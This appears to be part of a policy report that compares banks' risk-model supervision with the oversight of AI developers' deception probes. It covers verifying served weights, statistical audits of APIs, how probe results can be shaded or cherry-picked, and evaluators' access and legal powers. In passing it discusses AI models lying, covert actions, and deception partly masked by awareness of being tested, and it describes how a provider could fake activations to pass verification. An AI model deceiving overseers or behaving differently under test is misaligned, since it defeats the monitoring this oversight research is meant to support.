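Banks have less room to adjust one series to fit the other, because the Basel Committee requires them to compute the hypothetical result with the pricing software behind their reported daily profit and loss. A bank may feed the desk's market data into the risk model to remove differences in suppliers or in the time of day, but may not do the reverse. Similarly, a developer could use the same transcripts in both systems but should not remove the serving system's instructions to get a better match. The overseer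 would still have to trust that the second set of scores came from the serving system, because only the developer can record that system's activations.

### Proving which weights ran

A developer can identify a set of weights by its hash, a short code that is computed from the weights file and changes if any number in the file changes. The developer could submit the hash when it applies for approval, and an inspector could later check that an archived copy matches. But a match would not show which file had produced a customer's answer. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a registry would also have to record the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token and other settings.

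An overseer with its own copy of the weights could regenerate a sample of answers, but they might not match the originals exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the AI model was set to always output its highest-probability token.

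Their own method allows for this noise. An AI model normally gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they should nearly always draw the same token, and in the experiments they did more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token is from its own. With 300 tokens, this distinguished a 4-bit version of the model from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. When the provider also sent compressed activations, two tokens were enough. A small change in the randomness of token selection was harder to detect when honest providers used different hardware. The verifier also needs the model's weights, software it trusts and a set of honest runs to show how much noise is normal.

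Matching activations do not prove that the AI model generated the text. A provider could write any text, run the AI model it claims to use on that text afterwards, and send the resulting activations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such checks as proof of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". The checks could still help an overseer confirm that a probe score belongs to a particular transcript and set of weights, but they would not show that a customer received that transcript from that AI model.

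Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a computation without having the model's weights. Proving the whole computation is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that needed about 800 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion weights. In Lim and Yong's method, the provider proves only a sample. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary by publishing codes that it cannot later match to different numbers. The auditor then chooses which chunks the provider must prove. In a test on Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, the provider proved five of 163 chunks, the two connected to the input and output and three chosen at random. Proving them took 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds.

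Such a small sample is weak evidence about the whole computation. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is false, the auditor has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of finding it, and would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The auditor must also supply the random choice after the provider has committed. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could keep changing its commitments until the sample missed the false chunk. Each attempt would take 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small AI model.

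The method also introduces its own mismatch, because the proof covers a version of the AI model that uses simplified arithmetic. This version agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions. Lim and Yong note that proving a replay of the simplified version does not show that the ordinary version ran earlier. A developer would have to serve the simplified version to customers, or show separately that its probe gives similar scores on both versions.

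*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It checks random paths through the recorded activations against the correct weights. The method withstood the attacks its developers reported trying, but that is weaker evidence than a proof that no attack can succeed.

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation in isolation and certifies which code and data it used, so the developer doesn't have to prove the arithmetic. An overseer that trusts the hardware could compare the certified hash with the one filed at approval. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, put records from such hardware in the highest of their four grades of audit evidence, two grades above logs that the provider controls. They also warn that "integrity is not coverage". In a survey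 of web addresses that they cite, 74 readings stopped exactly at the software's limit of about 8 megabytes, so an authentic record might have covered only part of a page. Similarly, a developer could certify every answer from one server while running a different AI model on others.

### Checking a service from outside

People who can only send prompts to a service have to test statistically whether its answers follow the same distribution as those of a reference copy. Changes in numerical precision are hard to detect this way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three methods on three AI models, and none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two of the models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a 4-bit version of a small AI model with some prompts but not others.

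These methods can also wrongly reject honest providers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on coding services that used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. When a service switched off the AI model's reasoning mode, a permitted setting, three of the six rejected it every time. In the researchers' own comparisons with a single reference set-up, quadrupling the sample raised the average rate of false rejections from 23.7% to 37.0%, because harmless differences became easier to detect.

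Lu and colleagues avoid this by listing the permitted set-ups in advance. They reject a provider's claim only if no single set-up on the list can explain all the evidence. The average AUROC was 0.992 across 18 combinations of AI models, tasks and testing software. The method did worst, at 0.877, on AI models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a close relative.

The method assumes that the list is complete, that an honest provider uses one set-up throughout the audit, and that the auditor has answers from the genuine model for comparison. When the weights are secret, those answers come from the developer's own service. The method can then catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper AI model, but not a developer whose service differs from the copy it measured. To check the developer, an overseer would need reference answers from the measured copy.

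The list of permitted set-ups would also be useful for activation-based evidence. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-27B, three permitted changes affected the agent's behaviour more than three modifications of the weights did. The tests measured behaviour, not probe scores, but a developer has little reason to assume that such changes leave its probe unaffected. The developer should file the list with its application for approval and run the paired comparison in every set-up, because proving only that the weights are identical could miss the larger source of mismatch.

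## Discretion and under-reporting

A developer can use an approved method to measure the AI model it actually serves and still report a misleading figure. Approved methods usually leave some settings open, and the developer can pick the ones that give the most reassuring result. Banks have similar freedom with their risk models, and economists have studied how they use it.

### Shading, error and fraud

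Shading means choosing among permitted methods to make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the rules let a bank compute its VaR from any history of at least one year. The past year was calm and gives a VaR of $30 million, while the past three years include a crisis and give $45 million. A bank that picks the one-year history to lower its capital requirement is shading. Leaving the worst days out of the three-year history would be an error if staff did it by accident and fraud if they did it on purpose.

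An inspector who checks the calculation can find a day missing from the data. Shading is harder to catch, because the rules allow a one-year history and the bank can plausibly argue that older prices are a poor guide to current markets. A bank that sincerely believed this would file the same document. Researchers therefore study many banks and test whether reported risk is too low more often when banks have more to gain from a low figure.

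### Exceptions at weak banks

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, ran this test on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. From the banks' filings for 2002 to 2013 they collected 497 quarterly observations, each giving one bank's 99% VaR and its number of exceptions. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Because the high and low periods offset each other, the average for all years was 0.54, close to the expected figure.

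The financial crisis explains much of the jump. To find out whether it explains all of it, Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank has more exceptions in the quarter after its equity falls relative to its assets, when extra capital is most expensive to raise. Taking more risk should not by itself lead to more exceptions, because the bank should also report a higher VaR. The researchers compared each bank with its own average to remove lasting differences in skill, and allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

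A fall in equity of one standard deviation was followed by 1.17 more exceptions, more than twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues estimate that a VaR about 20% too low would produce a difference this large. As a rough check, if daily results follow a normal distribution, 1.8 exceptions in 63 days (the expected 0.63 plus 1.17) imply a VaR about 18% too low.

The best rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis. They would have lost equity and been surprised by their trading losses at the same time, without intending to under-report. Begley and colleagues still found the effect after leaving out 2007, when markets changed most abruptly, after leaving out the quarter in which Lehman Brothers collapsed, and after using a bank's earlier exceptions as a sign of a poor risk model. But when they left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could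 no longer distinguish the effect from zero with the full set of controls. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how banks reported in a crisis.

The researchers also compared banks likely to stay in the green zone with banks likely to be in the amber zone, where a bank's capital multiplier rises and its supervisor starts to ask questions. A bank with three exceptions or fewer in the past nine months can expect to stay green if it reports carefully. A bank with four to eight can expect to be in the amber zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks in the green group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those in the amber group averaged 2.38.

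A bank with several recent exceptions is also more likely to have a bad risk model than a bank with none, which could produce the same gap. Begley and colleagues therefore compared only banks with two to seven recent exceptions, and the averages were still 0.50 and 2.48. When they moved the border to places where the rules do not change, they found no meaningful effect. These results make bad risk models a less convincing explanation. However, only 24 of the 445 observations were in the amber group, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

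### Two estimates for one borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because two banks that lend to the same firm both have to estimate the chance that it will default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had chosen to use their own risk models for loans, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

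Behn and colleagues compared estimates for firms with a loan of each kind. For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 45% lower, depending on the controls, when the estimate counted towards their capital. The estimates that counted also under-predicted actual defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on average, a large error for loans whose average estimated chance of default was 1.8%. For loans whose estimates did not yet count, the researchers found no significant error.

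Yet banks charged about 0.9 percentage points more interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates. They would have had little reason to do so if they had believed those estimates. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the supervisor.

The higher interest could have other causes. A bank may have more market power over the customers whose loans it moved first, or hold less collateral on those loans. To address such differences, the researchers used the fact that, under the capital formula, lowering a default estimate reduces the capital requirement most when the borrower is already safe. Cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.5% lowers a loan's risk weight, the share of it that counts towards the capital requirement, by about 30 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers the weight by only about eight. The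 under-prediction was concentrated among the safer borrowers, as one would expect if banks were responding to the formula. Market power would not obviously produce this pattern in default estimates.

Behn and colleagues also found evidence against the explanation that rigid rules had kept banks from updating their risk models. If that were the cause, banks with more freedom should have done better, but capital requirements matched losses worse at banks that could estimate how much they would lose in a default as well as the chance of one. Overall, this study is stronger evidence of shading than the study of trading, because its comparison holds the borrower fixed and the pattern lasted through both the downturn and the recovery. The evidence from interest rates is the weakest part, since the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

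### The methods weak banks choose

Neither study shows which choices lowered the figures. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, compares three choices using what 17 large banks disclosed about their VaR methods between 2002 and 2019.

| Choice | More cautious option | Difference in reported VaR |
|---|---|---|
| How to generate scenarios | Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random price moves instead of only replaying past ones | About 10% higher |
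| How to get a ten-day figure | Scale up a one-day VaR instead of computing ten days directly | About 13% higher |
| How much history to use | More than the required one year | About 50% higher |

These are the researchers' most conservative estimates. On average, banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to choose the cautious option. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, adds that banks with a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less.

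The 50% figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed the length of its history during the period, so the figure compares different banks with different portfolios. Banks with longer histories also had about 38% more exceptions, mostly because of the crisis, which does not fit well with the idea that a longer history is safer. Some of the other results could also have an innocent explanation. Monte Carlo simulation is harder to run, and a bank short of capital may also be short of money for its risk department.

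The softer methods did produce more exceptions, but Mariathasan and colleagues found no meaningful effect on the chance of a penalty. Figures from Begley and colleagues suggest why. Before the crisis, the average bank had 0.09 exceptions a quarter. Assuming a normal distribution, its VaR was therefore about 2.98 standard deviations, compared with the required 2.33. The bank could have cut its VaR by a fifth, to 2.38, and still expected only about two exceptions a year, fewer than the 2.5 that the rule allows for. Banks are penalised under backtesting when their VaR is too low, but the test does little to stop a bank from lowering a cautious VaR when capital runs short.

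Requiring supervisors to approve changes to risk models may limit under-reporting somewhat. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 approved changes, of which roughly 60% lowered capital requirements. Banks with low equity were 12–14% less likely to get approval for a stricter model, but no more likely to get it for a looser one. The researchers suggest that these banks asked for looser models more often and supervisors refused. Banks disclosed only approved changes, so outsiders cannot count the refusals.

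### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how shading, error and misreporting can occur together. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders, one of whom became known as the London Whale for the size of his positions, held derivatives whose value depended on whether companies would default. The face value of these positions tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

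In mid-January, the office's VaR pushed the bank's total VaR above its internal limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Management raised the limit temporarily. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new risk model, and its reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not shrunk. With the lower figure, the traders added to their positions without breaching the limit. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

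The office had an arguable case for the change, because its staff thought the old model overstated the risk. But the new model came from inside the office, and the employee who ran it reported to its designer. The bank's reviewers approved it after only limited backtesting. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand.

One of the spreadsheet's formulas was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. JPMorgan's own investigators concluded that the error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much. In May the bank went back to the old risk model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

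The wrong formula seems to have been an accident, but a mistake in the other direction would probably not have lasted as long. If the spreadsheet had doubled the VaR, the traders would have exceeded their limit again and had every reason to check the formulas. In March, another of the bank's risk measures implied that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and one of the office's risk managers dismissed the new figures as "garbage". When people check only the results they dislike, the errors left uncorrected will tend to be favourable, even if they are honest.

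The traders went further when they valued their derivatives. These have a range of quoted prices, and the traders had normally used the midpoint. From late January they increasingly used the end of the range that made their losses look smaller. According to the subcommittee, the difference from midpoint valuations had reached $432 million by mid-March. The bank later had to restate its results for the quarter, though a single price slightly off the midpoint might have been defensible.

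### One portfolio, many risk models

Supervisors can expose the effects of banks' discretion by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio. Since the positions are identical, any differences in the results must come from the banks' methods, data or mistakes. The Basel Committee tried this in 1994, before it accepted banks' risk models, and again after the financial crisis. In January 2013 it published an exercise that included 15 banks and 26 portfolios, most of them simple (Basel Committee, 2013).

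The follow-up, described in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), tested 17 banks from nine jurisdictions on 42 portfolios, some of them complex. Supervisors also visited six of the banks to ask about their methods. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirements was 24–30% of the mean. If the requirements were normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 27, about a third of banks would have requirements below 73 or above 127 for the same positions.

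Banks disagreed partly about how far different positions offset one another. For the broadest portfolio, their estimates of how much this offsetting reduced total risk ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks add up to $100 million, a bank with the lowest estimate would report $40 million of risk and a bank with the highest would report $13 million.

The Basel Committee then recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of history, rule for ten-day figures and method of finding the 99% point. The spread between banks' results fell by only about a third. The remaining variation came from the profits and losses each bank had calculated for the portfolio on past days, which depend on its pricing formulas and market data. Standardising the obvious settings can therefore leave regulators with most of the variation.

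A wide spread does not by itself show that any bank is shading its figures. The Committee did not try to judge which banks were right, and it considers some variety desirable because banks with identical risk models might all make the same mistake at once. Supervisors can use outliers to decide where to start asking questions. The evidence of shading is much stronger if a bank reports low figures on one portfolio after another and is also short of capital.

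The European Banking Authority (EBA) now repeats the exercise every year. *VAR models at odds on forex, commodities, credit risks*, a Risk.net article about an earlier round with 50 banks, reports an average interquartile dispersion of 14% for the VaR of share portfolios. The EBA computes this as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum, so 14% means the upper quartile was about a third higher than the lower. Banks' estimates differed more for currencies, commodities and credit.

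The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 jurisdictions. According to the EBA, differences between banks' VaR figures remain historically low, but they are still larger for stressed VaR, which banks compute from a past period of crisis.

Some of this apparent progress may come from practice. A statement on the previous round, republished by Hungary's central bank (MNB, 2025), attributes the long decline partly to clearer instructions and to the banks' knowledge of the portfolios. A bank that sees the same portfolios every year can learn what other banks report for them without improving the figures for its own positions.

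### Free choices in measuring activations

A developer that reads activations has at least as many choices to make as a bank does. Most of these choices have no standard answer, so the developer can usually defend whatever it picks.

| Choice | How it can make a result look better |
|---|---|
| Layer | Report the layer where the probe happened to do best |
| Training data | Train the probe on the same kind of lie that the test contains |
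| Scoring rule | Try averages, maximums and different tokens, and keep the best |
| Threshold | Set it higher, which produces fewer alarms |
| Test set | Leave out the kinds of lie that the probe misses |
| Unit of counting | Report a share of turns, which is lower than the share of transcripts |
| Publication | Leave out probes and tests that gave unwelcome results |

A developer who can choose among ten layers, three training sets, three scoring rules and three thresholds has 270 possible versions of one probe. Choices like these have made a large difference in published work. Examples are the layer used in Liars' Bench and the unit of counting used in the figures on Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested.

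A developer can slant both its report of how good its probe is and its report of what the probe found. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores for honest and deceptive responses follow normal distributions of equal width. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it catches about 30% of deceptive responses. At 0.5%, it catches about 22%. If 2% of an AI model's responses are deceptive, the stricter threshold lowers the share of responses that raise an alarm from 1.59% to 0.94%. Either threshold would be easy to justify, so the developer could report 41% fewer alarms without any change in the AI model.

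Publishing the catch rate from one threshold and the number of alarms from the other would be worse still. Both figures would be true, but an overseer who combined them would overestimate how many lies the probe would have caught and so underestimate how many remained. The developer should take both figures from the same threshold.

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers skew their activation readings in their own favor. The threshold error in the 2025 deception probe made the result look better, but the researchers had published the code that revealed it, which suggests they weren't trying to hide anything. Anthropic has also changed its own published risk rating for the worse. The bank studies needed hundreds of observations and a count of exceptions to find a pattern. An overseer could not repeat them for AI because there are only a handful of developers and no such count.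 It would therefore be better to limit developers' opportunities to skew readings than to rely on detecting it afterwards.

### The best of 20 probes

Choosing which result to publish can inflate a figure even if every measurement is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.90. It tests each one on a limited number of responses, so the measured AUROC differs from 0.90 by chance. Suppose also that the standard error, the typical size of this difference, is 0.02. By a common approximation, this is the standard error for a test with about 130 lies and 130 honest responses.

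The developer publishes the highest of the 20 results. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result is

0.90 + 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.94

A single probe would have only a 6.7% chance of measuring above 0.93. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.933^20 ≈ 75%

The published probe appears to rank a lie below an honest answer about 6% of the time, but the true rate is 10%. The developer has said nothing false, and its staff may not think to report the other 19 probes, since trying several versions is a normal part of research.

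The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. The expected result is 0.92 for the best of five probes and 0.95 for the best of 100. The inflation is smaller if the developer tests every probe on the same responses, because an unusually easy set of lies then raises all the results. If the chance errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 averages about 0.93. Using four times as many responses also reduces the inflation, because it halves the standard error. The best of 20 independent results then averages 0.92.

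In practice some probes really are better than others, and a developer should look for the best one. The problem is using the same test to choose the probe and to report how good it is. If the developer runs the chosen probe once on new responses, the expected result in this example is 0.90 again. That would take about 260 more labelled responses, which are easy to get if planted lies are acceptable and much harder if the overseer wants realistic ones.

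Developers can select findings about the AI model in the same way. A developer might run several lie-detection probes before a release and publish results only from the one that raised the fewest alarms, on the grounds that the others were too noisy. That may well be true, but the probe with the fewest alarms may also be the one that misses the most lies. The overseer can't tell without seeing the other probes' results and the share of known lies each probe catches.

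### Limiting the choices

The most useful remedy is to require the developer to file the settings in advance as a condition of approval. The developer can still explore freely on one set of responses before it files, and then runs the probe once on responses it has not used before. Alternatively, an outside evaluator could set the threshold. This removes the selection effect, but the developer can still choose a kind of test it expects to pass, so the overseer also has to approve the kinds of lie in the test.

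A log of all runs shows how many attempts preceded the published result. If the log has 20 entries, an overseer knows that a reported 0.94 could easily reflect a true score of 0.90 and can ask for a new test. The log should be automatic, because staff who fill it in by hand have to decide what counts as a run and may leave out versions they regard as broken. The JPMorgan case suggests also recording when staff check for bugs. If they did so only after alarming results, the overseer should expect the remaining bugs to favour the developer. A second team could recompute every figure that the safety case relies on, whether alarming or reassuring.

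Common test sets would let an overseer compare AI developers' probes, as the imaginary portfolio lets regulators compare banks' risk models. Developers couldn't just exchange probes, because a probe works only on the AI model it was trained for. Instead, an overseer could choose an AI model whose weights are public, plant known lies in it, and ask each developer to build a probe for it using the developer's usual procedure. This would be better than the banks' exercise in one respect, because the overseer would know which lies each probe had missed.

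The exercise would test the procedure on lies planted in someone else's AI model, so good results may not carry over to the developer's own. Developers would also learn the test, as banks have learned the EBA's portfolios. The overseer could keep some of the lies secret and replace them regularly. It probably also shouldn't require every developer to use the same probe, because they would then all miss the same kinds of lie.

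### When the pressure is greatest

These controls take time, so an overseer might want to apply them most strictly where under-reporting is most likely. In the study by Begley and colleagues, the link between low equity and later exceptions was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%. It was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which could save more capital by under-reporting. Supervisors most needed reliable figures in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman's collapse, and in that quarter a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

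An AI developer would face a comparable temptation shortly before a major release, when a competitor is ahead and a bad reading would mean weeks of delay. The temptation is also greater when a result narrowly fails. If an overseer requires a catch rate of 95%, a developer whose probe catches 94.5% could pass by slightly changing the scoring rule, while one whose probe catches 70% would need a much more conspicuous change. Banks seem to respond to such incentives, since the German banks understated risk most where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. An overseer should therefore be suspicious if many results fall just above the required figure and hardly any just below it.

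A developer already under special review may be a greater risk than one with a clean record. Like a bank in the amber zone, it already faces much of the extra questioning and delay that a bad result brings, so another bad result may make little difference to it. An overseer should therefore insist most firmly on settings filed in advance and a fresh test for such a developer, rather than relax because it has already increased its scrutiny.

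## Access and independent reproduction

A bank cannot choose how much of its risk model the supervisor sees. The 2013 EU regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor lets ECB inspectors demand documents, copy records, question staff and enter a bank's premises, without warning if necessary. The ECB found the miscalculated default rates because its inspectors could go through the banks' calculations. Outside organisations that test AI models mostly have no such rights. They work by agreement with the developer, who decides which version they test, for how long, and whether they see any activations.

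### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to an AI model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Such access can still go well beyond a customer's, because the developer may show the model's raw written reasoning, switch off safety filters or supply a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

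With partial internals (grey-box access), the evaluator also sees some of the numbers inside the AI model, such as activations or the probability of each possible next token, and may be able to train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. With full internals (white-box access), the evaluator can read and change all the activations and train the AI model towards any goal it chooses.

Access to documents is a separate category. The documents may cover the training data, the settings of the public service, and the developer's own tests and safeguards. The table applies these distinctions to a developer's claim about a deception probe.

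| Access | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the AI model lies in the evaluator's tests, but not whether the probe notices |
| Documents only | Whether the method is sensible and the reported figures are consistent |
| Partial internals | Whether a probe catches planted lies that the evaluator wrote |
| Full internals | Whether changing the activations also changes behaviour |

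One kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator with every activation but no documents could not repeat the developer's result, because it would not know which layer, tokens, averaging rule and training examples the developer used. Evaluators also need enough time. A linear probe is quick to train, but writing several hundred realistic lies that the developer has not seen could take weeks.

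### What the law gives

The European Union has given its overseer the strongest powers. The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since August 2, 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, allows this when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the AI Act, or when the Commission wants to investigate Union-wide risks. The Commission has to give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

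*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the source code and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations are presumably part of that state, so the wording seems to cover both probes and steering. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would otherwise show the developer what the tests were.

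In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu reported that independent verifiers lacked the access to run such methods. This is still true of evaluators that work by agreement, but no longer of the Commission. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before its risk model counts, whereas a developer can release an AI model and cite its own activation readings without any evaluation under Article 92. So far the Commission has also used milder means. In November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

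The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers other than the one under evaluation. Because the field is small, the most experienced evaluators may find it hardest to show that they are independent. Apollo Research, for example, reports having worked with all the leading developers on tests before release. The rule doesn't exclude such organisations.

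Europe also has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part on severe risks, describes the Code as voluntary. Developers that sign it promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice. They say it could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match respectively to query-only access, partial access to a model's internals and full access to them. On that reading, a developer could sometimes comply without showing outside evaluators any activations. According to Apollo Research, an appendix lists activations among what a developer's in-house evaluators should have where appropriate.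 Apollo wants official guidelines on what outside evaluators should get.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

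Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it also has to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved nobody could apparently comply by reporting that. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An earlier version of the law required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

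Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require yearly audits by an independent third party. The audits start in 2028. Auditors must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audit tests whether a company keeps to its own published standards. An auditor would therefore have little reason to recompute a probe result unless the developer had made a commitment about probes in its framework. If a developer committed to filing its settings in advance and testing on fresh planted lies, the auditor could check whether it had done so.

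### What evaluators have been given

Evaluators have often had much less time than the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Suppressing that awareness by steering requires access to the model's internals.

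Evaluators sometimes get deeper access in joint projects. When Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how awareness of being tested affected o3's covert actions, they had to edit the model's written reasoning while it worked. Apollo notes that an evaluator with ordinary query access could not have done this. The experiment produced some of the best evidence on the subject, but it required OpenAI to take part.

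According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI formally confirmed to METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gives METR a reason to trust its own tests a little more, but it would have needed to see the internal results to judge whether they were sound or whether OpenAI had read them correctly.

METR also reviews developers' risk reports. An experienced reader can find a weakness without running a probe, as METR did when it questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing material for such a reader can also expose mistakes, as when Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident. But reviewing a report is a check on its argument, so the reviewer is unlikely to notice a wrong catch rate if the figure looks plausible.

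Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment based on non-public information. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get early access to the developer's next AI model, and the public may never learn that the developer refused. A bank, by contrast, can't respond to an unfavorable inspection report by choosing another supervisor.

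### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs to talk to the developer's staff, who know about abandoned experiments and doubts that never appeared in a report. A dispute at OpenAI concerns what staff may tell an evaluator. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

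OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

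The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher assigned to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. The public statements don't make clear what the researchers shared or what the policy allowed, so outsiders can't judge between the accounts. Whichever is right, the case exposes a weakness in voluntary access. If staff are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, it is safest for them to say less, and the evaluator can't tell that anything is missing. Written rules on what staff may disclose to a named evaluator would help. A bank supervisor relies less on such rules, because the law entitles it to explanations from the bank's staff.

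### Repeating a calculation and making a new measurement

An evaluator with enough access can repeat the developer's calculation or make its own measurement. Both are often called reproduction, but they reveal different errors.

Suppose a developer reports that its probe caught 285 of 300 planted lies, or 95%. An evaluator runs the same code on the same activations and also gets 285. This confirms that the developer reported the output correctly, but it doesn't show whether the 300 lies were a fair test. The evaluator then writes 100 new lies of kinds that the developer left out, and the probe catches 60. If its detection rate on these new lies were also 95%, it would almost never catch fewer than 85. A fairly small new test can therefore reveal a large error that rerunning the original test would not, however many times it was repeated.

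A bug in the code lies between these cases. An evaluator that only ran the released code of the 2025 deception probe would have confirmed its inflated catch rate. Rerunning JPMorgan's spreadsheet would likewise have repeated its error. Cooney and colleagues found the probe's bug because they also set the threshold as the paper described. Writing new code from a written description of the method is a good way to catch such errors, and it needs no new data.

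| Error | Rerun the developer's code | Write new code, same data | Measure independently on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report misstates the code's output | Found | Found | Not directly |
| The code does not follow the stated method | Missed | Found | Appears as an unexplained difference |
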